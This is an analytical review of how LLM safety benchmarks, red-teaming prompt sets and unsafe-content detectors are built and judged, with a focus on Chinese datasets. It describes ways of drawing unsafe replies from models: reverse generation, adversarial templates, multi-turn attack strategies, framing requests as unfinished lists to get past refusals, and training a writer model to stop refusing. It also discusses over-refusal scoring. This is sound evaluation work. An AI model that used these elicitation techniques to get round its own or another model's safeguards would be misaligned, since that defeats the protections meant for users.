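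Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely entirely on automatic tools, but argue that the classifiers are "relatively reliable" for building the dataset. As evidence, they cite an AUROC above 0.97 for Perspective on its own test data and an average F1 of 0.85 for the BAD classifier. They also cite a manual check of 100 cases, in which the tools were 86% accurate on response safety and 91% accurate on the context's category.

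Perez and colleagues found that classifiers such as Perspective, which ignore the dialogue history, had poor accuracy on chatbot replies, and they trained their own instead.

An accuracy of 86% does little damage if the errors are random and equally likely in both directions. For a context with a true rate of 0.4, the expected measured rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.86 + 0.6 \times 0.14 = 0.428$$

The first product is the share of replies that are unsafe and caught by the classifiers, and the second is the share that are safe but wrongly flagged. The classifiers' errors raise the measured rate from 40% to about 43%. The context's chance of getting at least five unsafe replies in ten from one chatbot then rises from 37% to 44%, and its chance of entering BAD+ rises from about 5% to 8%. Errors of this kind pull every rate towards 50%, so they would understate the highest rates.

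Classifier errors are much worse when they cluster on particular contexts than when they are independent. If every reply to a context is safe and each has an independent 14% chance of being flagged as unsafe, at least five of ten replies will be flagged less than 1% of the time. The context would pass this threshold with all three chatbots about once in 2.5 million attempts. If the classifiers instead misjudge every reply to 14 contexts in 100 and make no mistakes on the other 86, their accuracy is still 86%. But every reply to any harmless context among the 14 will be flagged, so that context is certain to enter the dataset.

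Collecting more replies reduces random errors but not clustered ones. The filter also concentrates clustered false alarms because it keeps whatever scores highest. A reverse model trained on the filtered data will then learn to generate more contexts of the same kind.

The manual check can't distinguish between these cases, because that would require someone to read several replies to each context. The reported accuracy also combines false alarms and misses. If the classifiers flagged about 80 of the 100 replies, as the averages on BAD+ suggest, the number of unsafe replies could be anywhere from about 66, if all 14 errors were false alarms, to about 94, if all were misses. With a sample of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 91%.

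The classifiers are good enough to find promising contexts, but not to rank Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2, whose averages differ by at most five points. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues recommend using it to find candidates that people or other classifiers then check.

### Later work that starts from the answer

Researchers have continued to generate prompts from answers, often for purposes other than building safety datasets. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) uses models that work from response to query, both to write queries and to score how well an existing query fits a response. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a model to predict the prompt from the response, then refines it to favour prompts that make the target behaviour more likely. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically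 Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found that natural-sounding questions generated from harmful answers often got past the safety training of current models, and suggested adding such questions to training data.

Starting from a text can also supply the harmless prompts in a dataset. *ExpGuard* (2026), which concerns content moderation in specialised domains, converts Wikipedia documents into pairs of instructions and responses and keeps only the instructions. It uses direct generation for the harmful prompts, which GPT-4o writes around technical terms. This division makes sense when harmless source text is much easier to find than harmful expert text.

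The best evidence that answer-first generation can expose failures in a more capable assistant comes from Shi and colleagues, who generated instructions from harmful text written by people. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 300 instructions from each of three datasets. GPT-4 graded its own replies as safe for more than 99% of the instructions from two existing safety datasets, but for only 59.7% of those from their own dataset. This surprised Shi and colleagues, because GPT-4 had flagged their instructions as unsafe to answer when it filtered the dataset.

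GPT-4 filtered the instructions, answered them and graded the answers, so this test is also circular. A second grader, Claude 3, rated even fewer of the replies safe (49.8%), so GPT-4's quirks as a grader are unlikely to explain the gap. The two graders may still share a definition of safety that other people would dispute.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated reverse generation only in English, on now obsolete chatbots with 314 to 365 million parameters, so their results give no direct evidence about Chinese. The training formula is not specific to English, so a Chinese reverse model should be fairly easy to train on pairs of contexts and responses. Scoring the replies would be harder, because the COLD detector tends to misclassify comments against prejudice. If a Chinese team used it to calculate induction success rates, it could count a chatbot's criticism of discrimination as offensive.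 The context that prompted the criticism could then be rated highly inductive, and the reverse model would learn to write more like it.

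## How do language models write and grade safety tests?

Reverse generation needed a specially trained model and relied on classifiers that mostly recognised toxic language. Once models could follow instructions, researchers could describe a harm in words, have one model write test questions about it and have another grade the replies. They could then test for many harms that had no classifier, but a language model's blind spots can affect both the questions and the grades.

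### A hand-written test with a model as judge

An early Chinese example is SafetyPrompts, a dataset that shares its name with the review by Röttger and colleagues. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the taxonomy of DiaSafety, which had the same lead author, to eight harm scenarios: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. It also added six kinds of adversarial instruction, such as giving the model a role to play or building a prejudice into an ordinary-looking question.

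Crowdworkers wrote 8,881 test prompts and earned double pay for any that drew an unsafe reply. The team published about a quarter of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

Each model under test gives one reply to each prompt. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model slightly older than ChatGPT, judges the replies. The team avoided ChatGPT because it sometimes refused to discuss unsafe text. InstructGPT reads each exchange as a conversation between two people and answers a question about the second speaker's reply. The team adjusted the question by hand for each category, so for crime, "Is it safe?" might become "Does it violate any laws or regulations?" A program then looks for the word "no" in the answer. The program has to account for the question's wording, because "no" means unsafe in answer to the first question but safe in answer to the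 second.

A model's score in each category is the share of its replies that the judge labels safe, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the 14 category scores. The smallest category has 162 prompts and the largest has 1,070, so one unsafe reply in the smallest lowers the overall score as much as six or seven in the largest.

ChatGPT came first with 98.37, while BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, scored 41.65. Of the 12 models on Sun and colleagues' published leaderboard, the top six did worse on the adversarial instructions than on the ordinary scenarios, but the bottom six did better. BLOOM, for example, scored 48.88 on the adversarial instructions and 36.24 on the ordinary scenarios. These scores contradict the team's conclusion that every model did worse on the adversarial instructions. A weak model may get a better safety score because it fails to carry out harmful instructions,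 just as it fails to carry out others.

### How a few thousand prompts became 100,000

The team then used GPT-3.5-turbo to write more prompts. For each request, a program picks three human-written prompts at random from one category and numbers them one to three under a heading that specifies ten prompts of that kind. The model continues the list from the fourth. Given three prompts about risky decisions, for instance, it might write one about driving after six beers. Changing the examples with each request keeps the output more varied than a fixed set would.

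Presenting the task as an unfinished list also got around GPT-3.5-turbo's tendency to refuse. In the insult category, the model always continued toxic examples with more toxic text.

The resulting set has 100,000 prompts in 13 categories, because the team withheld those on sensitive topics. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote a reply to each prompt. In the smallest category, 162 human prompts became 5,000, about 31 for each original, so many probably repeat the same ideas. The team does not describe testing whether the new prompts draw unsafe replies, so the set is better treated as raw material than as a test of known difficulty.

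Sun and colleagues suggest that developers could use the replies as examples of safe behaviour. But they also estimate that around 1.6% of ChatGPT's replies are unsafe, and at that rate about 1,600 of the examples would show unsafe behaviour.

### Multiple-choice questions need no judge

SafetyBench, the source of many questions in CHiSafetyBench, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English across seven categories. A program, rather than a judge model, checks the chosen option against the answer key, so grading takes little compute and works the same way in both languages.

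Like ChineseSafe, however, such questions test recognition rather than behaviour. A model that replies sensibly in conversation may also do worse on the test because the question format confuses it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *S-EVAL* that a fixed list of options limits the risks that can appear, because the model never writes its own reply.

### How S-Eval trains one model to write and another to grade

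The alternative that Yuan and colleagues built, S-Eval, uses open questions. They made both the writer and the judge from Qwen-14B-Chat, a chat model from Alibaba, in these steps:

1. The team defines the risks in a four-level taxonomy, with eight broad areas at the top and 102 specific risks at the bottom.
2. Professional content reviewers write or collect sample prompts for these risks, and the team gathers background material on each risk from the web.
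3. The team trains the writer on pairs. The input is a definition, some background material or an existing prompt, and the output is a suitable test prompt. This training also removes the model's habit of refusing such work.
4. The writer generates new prompts in Chinese and English. It can also rewrite an old prompt to make the intention less obvious.
5. A program removes near-duplicates, as well as prompts that several chatbots answer safely.
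6. The writer turns each remaining prompt into ten adversarial versions, using ten known methods.
7. The chatbot under test replies, and the judge gives each reply a label, a safety score from 0 to 1 and an explanation.

To train the judge, the team collected 100,000 replies from ten models. GPT-4 labelled and explained them, and specialists corrected its mistakes. The benchmark has 20,000 plain prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 adversarial ones.

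The filter in step 5 decides what the test contains. To find near-duplicates, the program calculates

$$S = 0.2 \times S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.8 \times S_{\text{wording}}$$

and treats two prompts as near-duplicates if $S$ exceeds 0.55. Wording counts four times as much as meaning, so two prompts with exactly the same meaning ($S_{\text{meaning}} = 1$) both survive if their similarity in wording is below about 0.44. The filter will catch copies but not one idea expressed in many ways.

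The filter for harmless prompts is also lenient. It keeps a prompt if the chatbots' replies have an average safety score below 0.95. If four of five replies score 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.07, the average is 0.81 and the prompt stays. BAD+ was far more selective, since it required each of three chatbots to fail at least half the time.

### Is S-Eval a better test?

Yuan and colleagues gave 11 models Chinese prompts from S-Eval and four earlier collections. The earlier collections include AdvBench and HH-RLHF, two English sets of harmful requests that the team translated by machine, and Flames, a hand-written Chinese set. The table shows the percentage of replies that S-Eval's judge rated safe for four of the models.

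| Model | AdvBench | HH-RLHF | Flames | SafetyPrompts | S-Eval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ErnieBot-4.0 | 99.0 | 90.1 | 81.9 | 97.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 99.6 | 92.7 | 81.5 | 97.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 94.7 | 54.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 94.6 | 75.8 | 70.9 | 92.3 | 46.7 |

S-Eval was the hardest test for all 11 models in Chinese. In English, it was the hardest for all but LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, for which Flames was slightly harder. S-Eval also separates the models better. Yi-34B-Chat is five points behind Qwen-72B-Chat on SafetyPrompts but 26 points behind on S-Eval.

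But S-Eval had already removed its own prompts that chatbots answered safely, and it did not filter the other four sets this way. The same filtering would also have made SafetyPrompts harder.

Their second comparison is fairer because all the prompts went through the same filter. They sent 1,000 requests for prompts about crime to their specially trained prompt-writing model and to two models without that training. Five chatbots then answered the prompts that passed the filter.

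| Writer | Requests refused | Usable prompts | Safe replies from the chatbots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 12.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0% | 19.0% | 71.9% |
| S-Eval's writer | 0% | 82.8% | 63.1% |

GPT-4's main problem was refusal, since about 60% of the prompts it did write were usable. Qwen-14B-Chat never refused, but most of its output was repetitive or harmless. The model trained to write prompts produced more than four times as many usable ones, and they were harder. This is good evidence for training a model for this task, although it covers only one of the eight risk areas.

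Of the 11 models tested in both Chinese and English, six had higher safety scores in Chinese and five in English. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, from a Chinese company, gave safe replies 66.6% of the time in Chinese and 77.4% in English, while Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro scored 53.9% in Chinese and 41.9% in English. When the team translated the prompts into other languages, ChatGLM3-6B had the highest score in Korean, mainly because many of its replies were irrelevant or repetitive. As with BLOOM, a high safety score may only mean that the model could not do the task.

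### Writing tests from regulations

S-Eval still relies on people to define new risks. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the text of a regulation and divides the work among four "agents", each a language model with its own instructions and tools.

The Specialist splits the regulation into individual rules, searches the web for real cases, and describes what a reply should and should not contain under each rule. The Generator writes an open question for each rule and several variants: an adversarial version, a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement, and a question about an image. It also writes a marking criterion for each question. The Evaluator puts the questions to the model under test and marks the replies.

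The fourth agent, the Analyst, looks for patterns in the passes and failures and gives the Generator instructions for the next round. If a model refuses to design a scheme for scoring citizens but helps design one for scoring tenants, the next round might contain more requests that look like ordinary business tasks. The system repeats this cycle for three rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, the EU AI Act, and Singapore's principles for AI in finance, but not on any Chinese regulation. The Specialist is supposed to look for examples that fit the document's society and language, so the method could probably be tried on the Chinese national standard.

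GPT-5's pass rate on the EU AI Act fell from 72.50% in the first round to 36.36% in the last. The later questions build on its earlier failures, so the decline shows how quickly the system found weak points. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 breaks European rules in most conversations. Because each model's questions depend on its own failures, two models face different questions by the last round, and their final scores are not directly comparable.

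The Analyst's contribution is less clear. When Wang and colleagues removed the Analyst's analysis, GPT-5's final score was 48.60%, so the analysis accounts for about 12 points of the 36-point fall. They call this version a static audit, but GPT-5 should have scored about the same on a static audit as in the first round, and they do not explain the remaining 24 points.

A pass rate is also not a legal finding. Wang and colleagues call their reading of the rules a technical interpretation, suitable for a preliminary audit. Many of the rules concern what organisations do with AI, such as identifying people in public by their faces, so somebody has to decide which chatbot replies would count as violations.

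### Testing whole conversations

Even well-written single questions miss failures that develop over a conversation. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 Chinese and English dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, covering six areas of harm and 22 scenarios, including healthcare, employment, travel and sport.

People and chatbots produced the dialogues together, as in BAD. An annotator started with a scenario, an area of harm and one of seven strategies for getting an unsafe reply, and wrote the first message. GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM answered, and the annotator adapted the next message to that answer. They continued until the dialogue was long enough or the attempt had clearly succeeded or failed. Experts then reviewed every dialogue twice. This method takes far more human work than S-Eval, but it lets the annotator respond to each answer. Using three chatbots also keeps one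 model's habits from dominating the dialogues.

At each turn, the model under test sees the recorded dialogue so far, including the original chatbot's replies rather than its own, and writes the next reply. Every model therefore gets the same test, but the test is artificial. If the original chatbot complied at the third turn, a model that would have refused still has to continue from that reply.

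The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, gives each reply marks from 1 to 10 for recognising the risk, handling it safely and keeping to a safe position under pressure. Cao and colleagues use the lowest mark in a dialogue as its score, because good replies do not make up for a dangerous one. A score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

Among 19 models, attacks succeeded most often against Baichuan2-7B-Chat (69.60%) and least often against ChatGPT-4o. Attacks that used faulty arguments or assigned the model a role worked well, but gradually changing the subject had little effect.

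The difference between Chinese and English results varied by model. OpenAI's o3-mini did notably badly in Chinese, and Yi-34B-Chat did well in both languages. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which was tested only in English, had the lowest English scores.

Under attacks that used faulty arguments, scores fluctuated for the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth. The annotators deliberately became more insistent as they went on, so the length of the conversation may not have caused the drop. A tester could separate the two effects by sending the same final message after a short history and a long one.

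The average scores make the ranking of models doubtful. Of the 18 models tested in both languages, 11 scored between 7.95 and 8.33 for recognising legal risks, and the other seven scored between 6.89 and 7.10. The lower group includes ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, while the higher group includes several small, older models such as ChatGLM3-6B. ChatGPT-4o resists attacks best overall, so it seems unlikely to be this much worse at recognising legal risks. The judge may have treated the two groups' styles of answer differently.

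### How far can testers trust the judges?

All of the open-ended tests depend on a judge model, and most of their makers compared its verdicts with people's:

| Judge | Sample labelled by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, for SafetyPrompts | none reported | – |
| S-Eval's judge | 1,000 replies in each language | 92.2% in Chinese, 88.2% in English |
| GPT-4-Turbo | the same replies | 78.0% in Chinese, 72.4% in English |
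| LLaMA-Guard-2, a detector from Meta | the same replies | 76.2% in Chinese, 69.3% in English |
| Search for typical phrases of refusal | the same replies | 74.1% in Chinese, 70.2% in English |
| GPT-4.1, for AgenticEval | 100 cases for each of three frameworks | 88.3% to 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, for SafeDialBench | 100 dialogues | over 80% |

The four rows on S-Eval's sample show balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe replies. The other rows show simpler percentages, so the two sets are only roughly comparable. Kappa for AgenticEval was between 0.77 and 0.81, which is high for judgements of this kind.

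S-Eval's judge had an advantage over GPT-4-Turbo in their comparison. The team had trained it on labels that followed their own definition of unsafe, while GPT-4-Turbo may have applied a different one. All the test replies also came from Qwen-7B-Chat, a smaller model in the same family as the judge. Even so, GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the English replies that people had labelled unsafe, which would seriously distort a benchmark.

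Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's English replies are unsafe. GPT-4-Turbo caught 47.6% of unsafe replies, and its published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of safe ones. It would therefore flag about 21% of this chatbot's replies:

$$0.40 \times 0.476 + 0.60 \times 0.029 \approx 0.21$$

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's replies are safe. With one judge, its safety score would be 79%. With S-Eval's judge, which caught 84.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 8% of safe ones, the score would be 62%. Because changing the judge alone can move a score by 17 points, scores from benchmarks with different judges should not be compared.

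Judges that disagree about individual replies can still agree on which chatbots are safer. Across 12 models, the safety scores from S-Eval's judge and LLaMA-Guard-2 had a correlation of 0.92, even though LLaMA-Guard-2 missed many more unsafe replies.

False alarms distort results more when a single bad verdict decides the outcome. S-Eval also reports how often at least one of the ten adversarial versions of a prompt succeeds, and in Chinese the average is 98.6%. But its judge wrongly flagged about 4.5% of safe Chinese replies. If all ten replies were safe and the errors were independent, the judge would still flag at least one of them 37% of the time. SafeDialBench has the same problem because it uses the lowest mark in each dialogue. If its judge wrongly gave 5% of safe replies a mark below 7, again independently, a model whose replies were all safe would fail 14% of three-turn dialogues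 and 40% of ten-turn ones.

### When the writer and the judge share a blind spot

In S-Eval, the judge also helps choose the prompts, so it can exclude cases that it misjudges, as the classifiers behind BAD+ can. If it labels the cheerful replies to the drunk driver as safe, the filter will discard his message as harmless. People who check the judge on replies to the remaining prompts won't find the mistake because they won't see this exchange.

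Testers could reduce the risk by using a judge from another model family for the filter, and by having people read a sample of the discarded prompts. AgenticEval partly separates the roles by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write its questions and GPT-4.1 do the other three jobs. But GPT-4.1 grades GPT-5, which is from the same company and came first under all three frameworks. GPT-5 may well have been the safest model, but a second judge from another company would make that result more convincing.

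Verdicts also depend on how the tester instructs the judge. When Yuan and colleagues asked S-Eval's judge to reason step by step before deciding, the share of unsafe English replies it caught fell from 84.1% to 79.1%, with almost no change in Chinese. When the judge grades a reply to an adversarial prompt, they show it the plain version of the request, because the adversarial version could confuse the judge as well as the chatbot. Anyone who reuses a published judge should copy such details or check its verdicts against human judgments again.

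### Why fixed tests lose their power

A published test becomes easier as developers train on its prompts, or as models get better at refusing obvious requests. *JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide an example. It reports that SafetyPrompts draws unsafe answers from ChatGPT only 1.63% of the time, compared with 73.86% for its own Chinese test.

But 1.63% is exactly 100 minus ChatGPT's score of 98.37 on the 2023 leaderboard, so the figure was probably copied from there. If so, the test was already too easy for ChatGPT when it was new. Liu and colleagues also give a success rate of 19.60% for SafetyBench. SafetyBench has only multiple-choice questions, so this is presumably the share that ChatGPT answered wrongly, which isn't comparable to a rate of harmful replies.

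S-Eval's comparison is better evidence that the test is ageing. Scores on the 2023 leaderboard ranged from about 42 to 98. A year later, nine of the 11 models that Yuan and colleagues tested in Chinese scored between 89.5 and 97.4 on a sample of SafetyPrompts. The prompts and judge differed from those used in 2023, but a test on which most models score above 89 no longer distinguishes well between them.

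JailBench gets its higher success rate by combining 540 questions with 20 adversarial templates. Across 13 models, the plain questions drew unsafe replies 3.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the combinations. Liu and colleagues chose the 20 most effective templates from a pool of more than 1,000. A developer could block those 20 and get a much better score without making the model safer in other ways, so this test may become outdated quickly too.

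### Regenerated tests and newer models

A more recent approach is to rewrite the whole test from time to time. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans government websites for new rules, adds categories to its taxonomy and generates fresh prompts. The system increased the number of risks from 314 to 335, partly based on six Chinese policy clauses. The prompts are in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, so the results don't measure how models behave in Chinese.

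The same judge graded 14 models on the 2024 prompts and on the new ones, both in English. A refusal earned 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Here are seven of the results:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
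| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The companies' filters blocked every prompt in the new test before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the two perfect scores do not measure the models' own behaviour. Like CHiSafetyBench's refusal rate, the scoring also rewards refusing questions that may deserve an answer, since some categories, such as advice in heavily regulated industries, are close to legitimate questions. Testing the same systems on a matching set of harmless requests would show how often they over-refuse.

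The old prompts still separate the other 12 models about as well as the new ones do, with scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.90 on the old set and from 0.20 to 0.91 on the new one. The average drop across all 14 models was only 0.06. The ranking changed more, with Kimi K2 falling from second to seventh among the 12. It may have learned to refuse mainly the older style of prompt, or the new prompts may suit it less. Models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the new prompts and graded all the replies, so a second judge would be useful here too.

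*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports child safety results in both Chinese and English. Its benchmark averages scores for five qualities of a reply, including safety and suitability for the child's stage of development. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest English average of 13 models, at 3.31. Here too, the effect of language depends on the model. Among the Llama models, the gap between the languages was smaller in larger models. Llama 3.2-3B scored 2.79 in English and 2.25 in Mandarin, while Llama 3.3-70B scored 3.14 and 3.07. Gemma 3-4B did slightly better in Mandarin.

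Some researchers have gone back to writing tests by hand. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, argue that prompts written by a model reflect that model's training, and that models poorly imitate the slang, altered characters and hesitant phrasing that Chinese users employ to get past filters. They add that judge models often misread such phrasing. These claims are plausible, but the study does not measure them or test any chatbots.

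The dataset by Zaghouani and colleagues has 1,897 Chinese prompts, of which 1,544 have complete labels for whether a model should refuse, redirect the user or answer normally. A single native speaker wrote every prompt, so the prompts reflect one person's habits rather than one model's. The labels also closely follow the topic. All 501 prompts about drugs and illicit trade are labelled for refusal and all 397 satirical prompts for redirection, so a model could get those right by recognising the subject alone. Zaghouani and colleagues consider the satire harmless and chose redirection to avoid over-refusal, but deflecting a harmless joke is arguably over-refusal too.

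## How are training sets for unsafe-content detectors built?

A detector learns from labelled examples, whereas a safety test can consist of prompts alone. The training examples may also need to include responses, and many must be harmless so that the detector learns to tell safe content from unsafe content. Sun and colleagues had people write fewer than 9,000 prompts for SafetyPrompts. The detectors of 2025 and 2026 were trained on several hundred thousand examples or more, and their developers used language models for much of the writing and labelling.

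### What people did for ShieldLM

In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) still had people label every example. They took English prompts from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers with human safety labels, and Chinese prompts from SafetyPrompts, then collected responses from a range of language models. Annotators labelled 14,387 prompt–response pairs, of which 13,252 were for training (7,584 in Chinese and 5,668 in English).

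An annotator labeled each response safe, unsafe or controversial. For a controversial response, the annotator also wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. For example, if a user expresses a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject, a loose rule might allow the response, while a strict rule might require the chatbot to correct the prejudice. The detector learned to apply the rule it was given. Half the time, the training program mixed in unrelated rules, so the detector also had to work out which one applied.

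GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each example after seeing the human label and any rule. The detector learned to give its label before its explanation. Training without the explanations lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 5.3 percentage points on four test sets. The explanations are less useful as evidence of why the detector flagged something, because GPT-4 was asked to justify the label it received, even if that label was wrong.

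Some of the labels were probably wrong. One person labelled each training example, while three people labelled each test example and agreed roughly 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to use single labels for training, but another annotator might well have labelled a noticeable share of the training examples differently.

They did not use GPT-4 to label the data because, in a trial on about 1,800 pairs from BeaverTails, it matched the human labels only 65.1% of the time. They read 50 of the disagreements and found 42% of those controversial, so part of the gap came from different standards. They conceded that human labelling is hard to scale and suggested a partly automatic approach for the future.

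### Four more automated datasets

The Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard's training set from 1.19 million samples, 26.6% of them in Chinese and 21.9% in English. Yu and colleagues built CHILLGuard only for Chinese. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by the SingGuard Team at Ant Group, covers attacks on AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other software. Its categories include stealing passwords and tricking an agent into deleting files, but not ordinary harmful content such as violence. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a detector that checks a response while the chatbot is writing it, so that an application can stop the response partway.

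| Training set | Size | Where the prompts come from | Where the unsafe responses come from | How examples get their labels |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 13,252 | Existing datasets | Various language models | One person each |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | Models, guided by examples and keywords | Mainly base models | Vote among Qwen models, plus some human labels |
| CHILLGuard | 405,007 | Web texts, real users and existing datasets | None in the new pipeline | Vote among four models, with a fifth for ties |
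| SingGuard-NSFA | 1.21 million | 74 models, guided by definitions | The same 74 models | Models must agree |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (English) | 584,575 | An earlier prompt dataset, plus new material | Models with weakened safety training | Judge models |

### Finding or writing prompts

A language model tends to repeat itself when asked to write many dangerous questions. Qwen Team reduced this repetition by dividing each harm category into narrower topics, collecting sample prompts for each, and having models write more. They also gave the model one keyword at a time, so for explosives it wrote separate prompts about different named substances. This makes the vocabulary more varied, but only within the list of keywords.

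Yu and colleagues wanted prompts closer to what people write online, so they started from real text:

1. The team chose 20 keywords for each of CHILLGuard's 31 risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro expanded these to about 80 per risk, or 2,480 in total.
2. A program searched Quora, X and Weibo for the keywords in Chinese and English, and collected about 480,000 texts.
3. For each new prompt, the program searched this collection using the name of a risk and a few of its keywords. It kept the 100 closest texts and picked five at random.
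4. A language model turned the five texts into questions that a user might ask, changing as little as possible.

This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents found by a search. The random choice in the third step keeps the program from reusing the same few texts. For the fourth step, the team chose a model without the usual safety restrictions because other models might refuse, as GPT-4 often did when asked to write test prompts for S-Eval. This produced 59,520 prompts, an average of 1,920 per risk.

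The team also obtained 46,742 prompts that real users had sent to Chinese chatbot services. Most served only as seeds, from which a model produced 109,312 rewordings. The model made the harmful ones less direct, for example by replacing a word with one that sounds similar, alluding to a historical event or using irony. Only 3,697 of the original prompts entered the dataset, and 3,100 of those were harmless, so CHILLGuard's training and test sets contain just 597 harmful prompts in a real user's own words.

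About 70% of the 405,007 training samples came from two existing multilingual collections, PolyGuard and OpenGuardrails. The rest came from the new pipeline, with rewordings making up 19% of the total, prompts based on web texts 10%, and unaltered user prompts less than 1%. All 51,745 test samples came from the new pipeline. The team found no near-copies between the training and test sets, but its check compared short sequences of text, so it could miss two different rewordings of the same idea.

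SingGuard-NSFA started by giving 74 open models a definition of each of 160 kinds of dangerous request, which makes 11,840 combinations of model and risk. It kept at most one successful example from each combination as a seed for a second round. It then limited each risk to about 1,000 second-round samples, balanced across the models so that no model's style would dominate. However, many of the 74 models belong to the same families, so they probably provide less variety than the number suggests.

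### Getting models to give unsafe responses

Assistants trained to be safe rarely produce the unsafe responses needed to train a detector. Qwen Team therefore used base models to generate them, since these models have learned to continue text but have not been trained to act as assistants. They also collected the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, because it can contain dangerous material even when the final answer does not.

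For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues collected refusals and careful answers from ordinary assistants, and most of the harmful answers from models with weakened safety training. Of the 478,532 responses, 144,721 were unsafe, and 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first word. A detector could therefore do well by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the response.

The team tested for this with 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which one response stayed safe and the other became harmful partway through. The detector flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Given the drunk driver's message, it might have labeled "have a safe trip" and "call a taxi" the same way, because the mention of six beers would already have determined the label.

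### Harmless examples that look harmful

Builders can discourage such shortcuts by pairing unsafe examples with similar safe ones. Qwen Team paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the detector would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. This pair is fairly easy, since the noun alone distinguishes the two questions. The detector would learn more from a harmless question on the same topic, such as how bomb disposal teams work.

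The SingGuard team had its models write pairs of prompts, one risky and one harmless, with wording as similar as possible. It removed near-duplicates within the risky prompts and within the harmless ones, but didn't compare the two groups, because that might have deleted one half of the closest pairs, which are the most useful. To train the part of the detector that recognises a particular threat, the team combined the harmless prompts from these pairs with examples of other threats and with ordinary requests.

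HaloGuard 2.0's later data used the strictest pairing, matching every safe response with an unsafe response to the same prompt that had similar length and vocabulary. About half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly, perhaps with a warning or a refusal, before giving harmful information. The models wrote the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so Lenin and colleagues knew exactly where the harm began.

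In one of two failed attempts, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms fell by half, but the share of unsafe responses the detector caught also fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

In the other, different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses in each pair. The detector's accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six public tests hardly changed. The team suspects that the detector had partly learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

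Other datasets may have the same weakness. If most of Qwen3Guard's unsafe responses came from base models and most of its safe ones from polished assistants, a detector could use writing style as a clue to whether a response is safe. Qwen Team also included human-written responses, which should help, but does not report testing for this problem.

CHILLGuard's rewordings raise a similar concern. The instructions for harmful prompts specified irony, allusion and sound-alike words, while those for harmless prompts specified plainer changes, such as adding details, changing the tense or turning a question into a statement. A detector trained on both might learn to treat puns as a sign of harm. Testing it on harmless jokes and satire written with the same techniques would be an easy way to check, and if the detector flagged them, they would make good training data.

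### How much does a vote improve the labels?

With label voting, several models label an example and the majority decides. Suppose three models are each right 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.86^3 + 3 \times 0.86^2 \times 0.14 = 0.636 + 0.311 = 0.947$$

The vote is right 94.7% of the time, so it has removed more than half of the errors.

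That calculation depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three always fail on the same examples, the vote is no better than one model. The table also shows an intermediate case, where all three are wrong about the same 10% of examples and make their other mistakes independently.

| Mistakes of three models that are each 86% accurate | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---:|
| Independent | 94.7% |
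| Mostly shared | 89.5% |
| Identical | 86.0% |

Models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, such as missing that a Mandarin blessing has a different meaning in Cantonese, and adding a fourth such model will not help. Models may also share mistakes because they learned from each other's output or from the same public safety datasets.

This is a particular concern for Qwen3Guard because all of the voters that Qwen Team names are Qwen models. The team compared the combined labels with a human-labelled set and found an F1 above 0.9. That is a good result, but it applies to the kinds of text in that set, and the team does not say how much better the vote was than the best single model.

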